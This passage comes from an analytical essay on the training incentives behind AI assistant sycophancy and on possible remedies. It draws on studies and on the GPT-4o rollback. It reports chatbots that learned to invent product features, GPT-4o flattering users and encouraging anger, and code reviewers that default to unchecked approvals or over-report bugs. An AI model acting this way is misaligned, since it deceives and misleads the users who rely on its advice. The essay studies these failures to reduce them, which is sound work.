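| True statements it called false | 38.5% | 51.5% |

The model learned to tell true statements from false ones, which it couldn't do before, but it also became more likely to call any statement false, and now rejects just over half of the true ones. Some of the change comes from the model finishing the task more often. Before training, it gave no verdict on 38 percent of the statements. On an existing benchmark's test of sycophancy, its score rose only from 14.6 to 19.5 percent, which could be chance with 61 problems. On another test from the same benchmark, its score rose from 40 to 87 percent, but the benchmark contains only false statements, so a model that called everything false would get full marks.

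Verifiable rewards also seem to do little about sycophancy on subjects they don't cover, since rewarding a model for correct sums gives it no reason to stop agreeing with people about politics. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Two of them, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, finished training with a round of verifiable rewards. After that round, their sycophancy scores on three tests rose in five of the six comparisons, usually by less than 5 points. The largest increase was in how often OLMo 3 agreed with users' stated opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy, which rose from 82 to 94 percent.

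Their other results suggest that better-informed raters alone would have left most of the sycophancy in place. Before training on raters' preferences, but after training on example conversations, the three models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent as high as they were after both. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Raters may still be an indirect cause, since leading AI models that had already learned from raters wrote many of the example conversations. But a company probably needs to clean up its examples as well as its ratings, especially as these models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference comparisons.

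### Deducting points for agreement

A company could also subtract points from any reply that agrees with the user. This works if raters know the truth and enjoy agreement, but not if they can't tell who is right.

Suppose one group of raters knows the correct answers and gives a reply 1 point for accuracy and 1.4 for agreeing with the user. When the user is right, an agreeable reply earns both, so it scores 2.4 points more than a disagreeable one. When the user is wrong, it scores only 0.4 more, because the disagreeable reply earns the point for accuracy. Suppose a second group can't check the answers and treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. These raters give the agreeable reply 0.4 points more whether the user is right or wrong. If the company looked only at cases where the user is wrong, it couldn't tell the two groups apart.

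Here is how often an assistant would agree with users after the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues analyze (with *β* at 1 and a starting rate of 50 percent), before and after the company deducts 1.4 points for agreement:

| Raters | The user is | No deduction | Deduction of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the truth, enjoy agreement | Right | 92% | 73% |
| Know the truth, enjoy agreement | Wrong | 60% | 27% |
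| Can't tell who is right | Right | 60% | 27% |
| Can't tell who is right | Wrong | 60% | 27% |

The deduction cancels knowledgeable raters' taste for agreement and leaves their concern for accuracy, but with the other raters it makes the assistant disagree regardless of who is right. A smaller deduction of 0.4 would make it agree half the time, again regardless of who is right. These other raters' choices don't distinguish good agreement from bad, so the assistant can't learn the difference from them, whatever the deduction.

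Deducting points only where raters reward mistakes would help. Shapira and colleagues took many prompts containing a user's error and sampled, for each one, 64 replies that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. But a company would have to know which prompts those were, and it could then often score the replies by correctness instead.

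In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried to remove five reward models' sensitivity to agreement instead of deducting points. They added a user's suggested answer to multiple-choice questions and measured the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between replies that agreed with the suggestion and replies that didn't. They then erased that component before the model computed its score.

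This removed much more good agreement than bad. Averaged over the five models and four sets of questions, the rate at which the reward models favored a wrong suggestion when they would otherwise have picked the right answer fell from 44 to 38 percent. The rate at which they accepted a user's correction when they would otherwise have been wrong fell from 51 to 27 percent. One model got worse on both counts on school mathematics, where its acceptance of right suggestions fell from 96 to 28 percent and its acceptance of wrong ones rose from 76 to 89 percent. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is tangled up with useful information in these models. We would expect this if the models had learned from raters who couldn't tell good agreement from bad, but it could also reflect how the models store information.

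### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that gave users' own ratings a larger role in training. By April 27, OpenAI recognized that the model was too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day.

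The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weights can do this. Suppose a correction scores 1 point higher than an agreeable reply on the main signal but 2 points lower on users' clicks. If clicks have 25 percent of the total weight, the correction wins by 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 points. If they have 40 percent, the agreeable reply wins by 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 points.

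OpenAI didn't catch the problem in its checks before release. It had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' feedback.

Clicks alone can't show whether those users enjoyed the agreement or believed it. The flattery and the encouragement of anger look more like catering, since neither does much to make a model seem well informed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This should help if users mistakenly believed the agreement, because some will eventually find out that the advice was bad. It will help much less if they like agreement, since people can enjoy flattery for years. Three weeks of it didn't put off Ibrahim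 and colleagues' participants.

OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and hold back a model over its behavior even when users liked the model. This is probably the safest part of the remedy, because it works regardless of why users liked the model.

### Ratings after the outcome

When raters can't learn the truth before they rate an answer, they could in theory keep an uninformed assistant honest by favoring the less expected of two plausible answers, but few are likely to do so. It would be more practical to let them rate the advice after they learn how it turned out.

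Waiting five years for the furniture shops' accounts would be too slow, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the outcomes in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). In their main experiment, a chatbot advised a shopper who was choosing among three products. The shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the products' features. An AI model played the shopper, decided what to buy and compared the service from two chatbots. In ordinary training, it compared them straight after the conversations. In hindsight training, it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each type of advice.

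With immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The simulated shoppers became more satisfied as training went on, while their purchases got worse. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of a chatbot from one kind of training or the other:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
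| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from people returning products | 64% | 23% |

(A decision scores 1 for the cheapest suitable product, less for a dearer one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product.)

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. Raters behave this way when they want good advice but can't recognize it, so hindsight is the right remedy for them. The experiment is much weaker evidence about raters who enjoy agreement, because the AI shopper presumably took no pleasure in flattery, and the human participants were shopping to meet someone else's requirements, so they had no opinion of their own to defend.

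The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. Its outcome depends on which product the shopper buys, not on how the chatbot described it, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating.

Hindsight training on shopping only slightly reduced sycophancy outside shopping, though. On a standard benchmark where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.667.

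The feedback in the experiment was also incomplete, because only buyers learned whether the product was suitable. A chatbot that depended on ratings like these could avoid bad ones by talking people out of buying.

### When only one answer gets checked

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, enough feedback makes a consultant honest, but that feedback, the shops' accounts, is equally likely to arrive whether he says yes or no. Feedback can make a speaker less honest if he can avoid it by keeping quiet.

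Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2018), in *Reputation and news suppression in the media industry*, study a newspaper that finds evidence of a corruption scandal. If it prints the story, a court case may reveal the truth. If it prints sports news instead, readers will never know whether there was a scandal. Readers think a scandal is as likely as not, so the newspaper has no reason to lean toward their prior. A first-rate newspaper is always right and prints what it finds. Suppose an ordinary one is right 80 percent of the time and wants readers to think it is first-rate. Solving the model gives the share of its scandal stories that it will suppress:

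| Chance that printing reveals the truth | Readers think it 50% likely to be first-rate | Readers think it 80% likely to be first-rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 23% |
| 100% | 12.5% | 50% |

More feedback makes this newspaper less honest. If the truth is sure to come out, printing the story carries a one-in-five chance of disgrace, while staying silent is safe, especially for a newspaper that readers already admire. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez give the example of Newsweek, whose editor held back the Lewinsky story in 1998 for fear that an error would damage the magazine's reputation. The Drudge Report, a much less influential website, published it.

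An AI code reviewer can have similar incentives. If it reports a bug and gives an input that makes the program fail, anyone can run the program and see. If it calls the program correct, no test can fully confirm that. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models with a reward of *b* for every verdict of "correct" and *r* for every bug report that passed a check. If a model's bug reports pass with probability *p*, each one earns *pr* on average, so reporting bugs should pay when

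*pr > b*

For one coding model, *p* was 0.735 before this training, so the reward for a valid bug report had to be more than 1.36 times (1 / 0.735) the reward for an unchecked "correct."

The experiments, which also covered logic puzzles and school mathematics, mostly confirmed this. No model trained above the threshold ended up giving the easy verdict nearly every time, although some came close early on. Most models trained below the threshold did, except for a few that improved at the task quickly enough to recover. But rewarding objections too heavily also did harm. When *pr* was three times *b*, two coding models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

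A company that can't check an assistant's approvals should therefore give extra reward for objections that prove correct, but not too much. It has to measure false alarms as well as missed mistakes, because if it measured only missed mistakes, the most contrarian model would look best.

### Watching decisions instead of results

Feedback can also backfire when it shows the listener too much about what the speaker did. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) finds that seeing the consequences of an expert's decisions helps, but seeing the decisions themselves can encourage conformity.

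Suppose the chief executive hires a manager to decide where to open shops. Half of the possible sites are good, and half of all managers are able. An able manager always recognizes a good site but can only guess about a bad one, while a poor manager guesses about both. Able managers' research supports opening a shop 75 percent of the time and poor managers' research 50 percent, so a decision to open is a sign of ability.

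If the chief executive expects the manager to follow his research, and later sees both his decision and the quality of the site, this is the probability she will give to his being able:

| Decision | The site was good | The site was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Don't open | 0 | 1/2 |

Opening never makes him look worse, so he has a reason to open shops everywhere, and only half of his decisions will be right. If she saw only whether each decision was right, he would do best to follow his research, and five-eighths of his decisions would be right. Fund managers have a similar reason to do what looks clever. When Prat was writing, American funds had to publish their holdings every six months, and a manager could rearrange them just before the reporting date.

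An AI company can sometimes score a model's results without looking at how the model got them, whereas a client has to read a consultant's advice to judge it. If a program checks only whether software works, the model gets no credit for writing it the way a rater would expect. A rater who reads every step may reward the steps that look expert to him. Prat's chief executive learns both the manager's decision and its outcome, and the manager still conforms. So showing raters more of a model's reasoning could increase conforming even if they also see the right answer.

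### Questions with no answer

Nobody can reveal the correct answer to a question of values, such as whether a city should ban single-use plastics or who behaved worse in a quarrel. Thaler found that paying people to seem truthful made them lie more, so rewarding assistants that users rate as honest might also make them less truthful.

A company can check whether the reply depends on what the user wants to hear. It can ask the same question on behalf of users on opposite sides, and give the assistant more points if it reaches the same conclusion for both.

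That score alone would favor an assistant that never changed its answer. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) addresses this by separating pressure from evidence. It pairs each question with two texts that support opposite positions, and varies the pressure from none to strong claims of authority. A model should give the same answer at every level of pressure but a different one when the text changes. The reward has a separate term for each requirement, because a model that ignores both the pressure and the text would meet only the first.

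This remedy doesn't require the company to decide who is right, and it reduces slant whatever caused it. But it won't make users who enjoy agreement happier. Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the version of the assistant that put accuracy first, so a company that makes its assistant even-handed may have to accept lower ratings.

### Evidence that users never see

Assistants also influence how much feedback their users get, because they often choose the evidence. This caused the problem in Batista and Griffiths's experiment, where people looked for a rule about sets of three numbers and ordinary GPT-5.1 supplied the examples.

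Suppose someone who has seen 2, 4, 6 is evenly divided between the true rule, "even numbers," and a narrower one, "even numbers that rise by two." Suppose also that one in ten sets of even numbers rises by two. She suggests the narrower rule, and the assistant, trying to help, offers 8, 10, 12 because it fits. If she takes this as a random example, it is ten times as likely under the narrower rule, so her confidence in that rule should rise from 50 to 91 percent. Her reasoning is correct, but it makes her more confident in the wrong rule. A randomly chosen set of even numbers would have had a 90 percent chance of refuting her guess.

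People's confidence moved in the way this reasoning predicts. It is on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Source of examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Told to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Random examples helped about twice as many people as examples chosen to contradict them. A contrarian assistant still chooses its evidence based on what the user thinks, so it isn't a substitute for an unbiased assistant.

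The task was abstract and nobody had much at stake, so the effect might be larger or smaller for beliefs that people care about. But the effect is a problem for remedies that rely on users to discover mistakes, because users will stay satisfied with an assistant that keeps contrary evidence from them. In the numbers game, 16 percent of the people who got random examples left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the assistant set out to confirm. A company that judged these assistants by how many people stayed to the end would have chosen one of the worst.

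### Competition between AI companies

If users enjoy agreement, competition between AI companies should make assistants cheaper but no more candid. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, each newspaper must choose one slant for all its readers, but an assistant can adopt a different slant for each user, so one company can please everybody. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it was working on letting users choose among several default personalities. This could help people who want candor, but it would also help those who want flattery.

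If users want accuracy, rivals can help by exposing one another's mistakes. A user who doubts an assistant's reply can ask another assistant, and a company that expects this has more reason to train for accuracy. Rivals can also discourage silence. In Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez's model, suppose readers have a 40 percent chance of learning about a scandal from other newspapers if one newspaper stays silent, and a 60 percent chance if it prints the story. Suppose they also think that newspaper is 50 percent likely to be first-rate. It will then print every scandal it finds as long as its sources are right more than about 56 percent of the time. With no rivals, it would suppress some stories unless its sources were always right.

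AI companies may not be independent enough for this to work well. Yang and colleagues note that leading AI models wrote many of the example conversations that other developers use. Two assistants that learned from the same model may share its mistakes and confirm them, much as newspapers with a single owner do in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. A second opinion is most useful when the second assistant has better information, for example because it looked up the figures.

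Experiments on individual users give some indirect evidence of which account fits the market. Just over half of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the agreeable assistant for personal advice, so a candid rival could have kept a sizable minority of them. On factual questions, many participants in the 2024 experiment stopped relying on a chatbot that agreed with every guess. Competition may therefore reduce sycophancy where people can easily check the answers but reward it where they can't.

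A more direct test would track assistants' prices and sycophancy as new rivals appear. If prices fell but sycophancy stayed the same, users would seem to be getting the agreement they want. If sycophancy fell mainly on subjects where people often ask a second assistant, the companies had probably been trying to look accurate to users who couldn't check.
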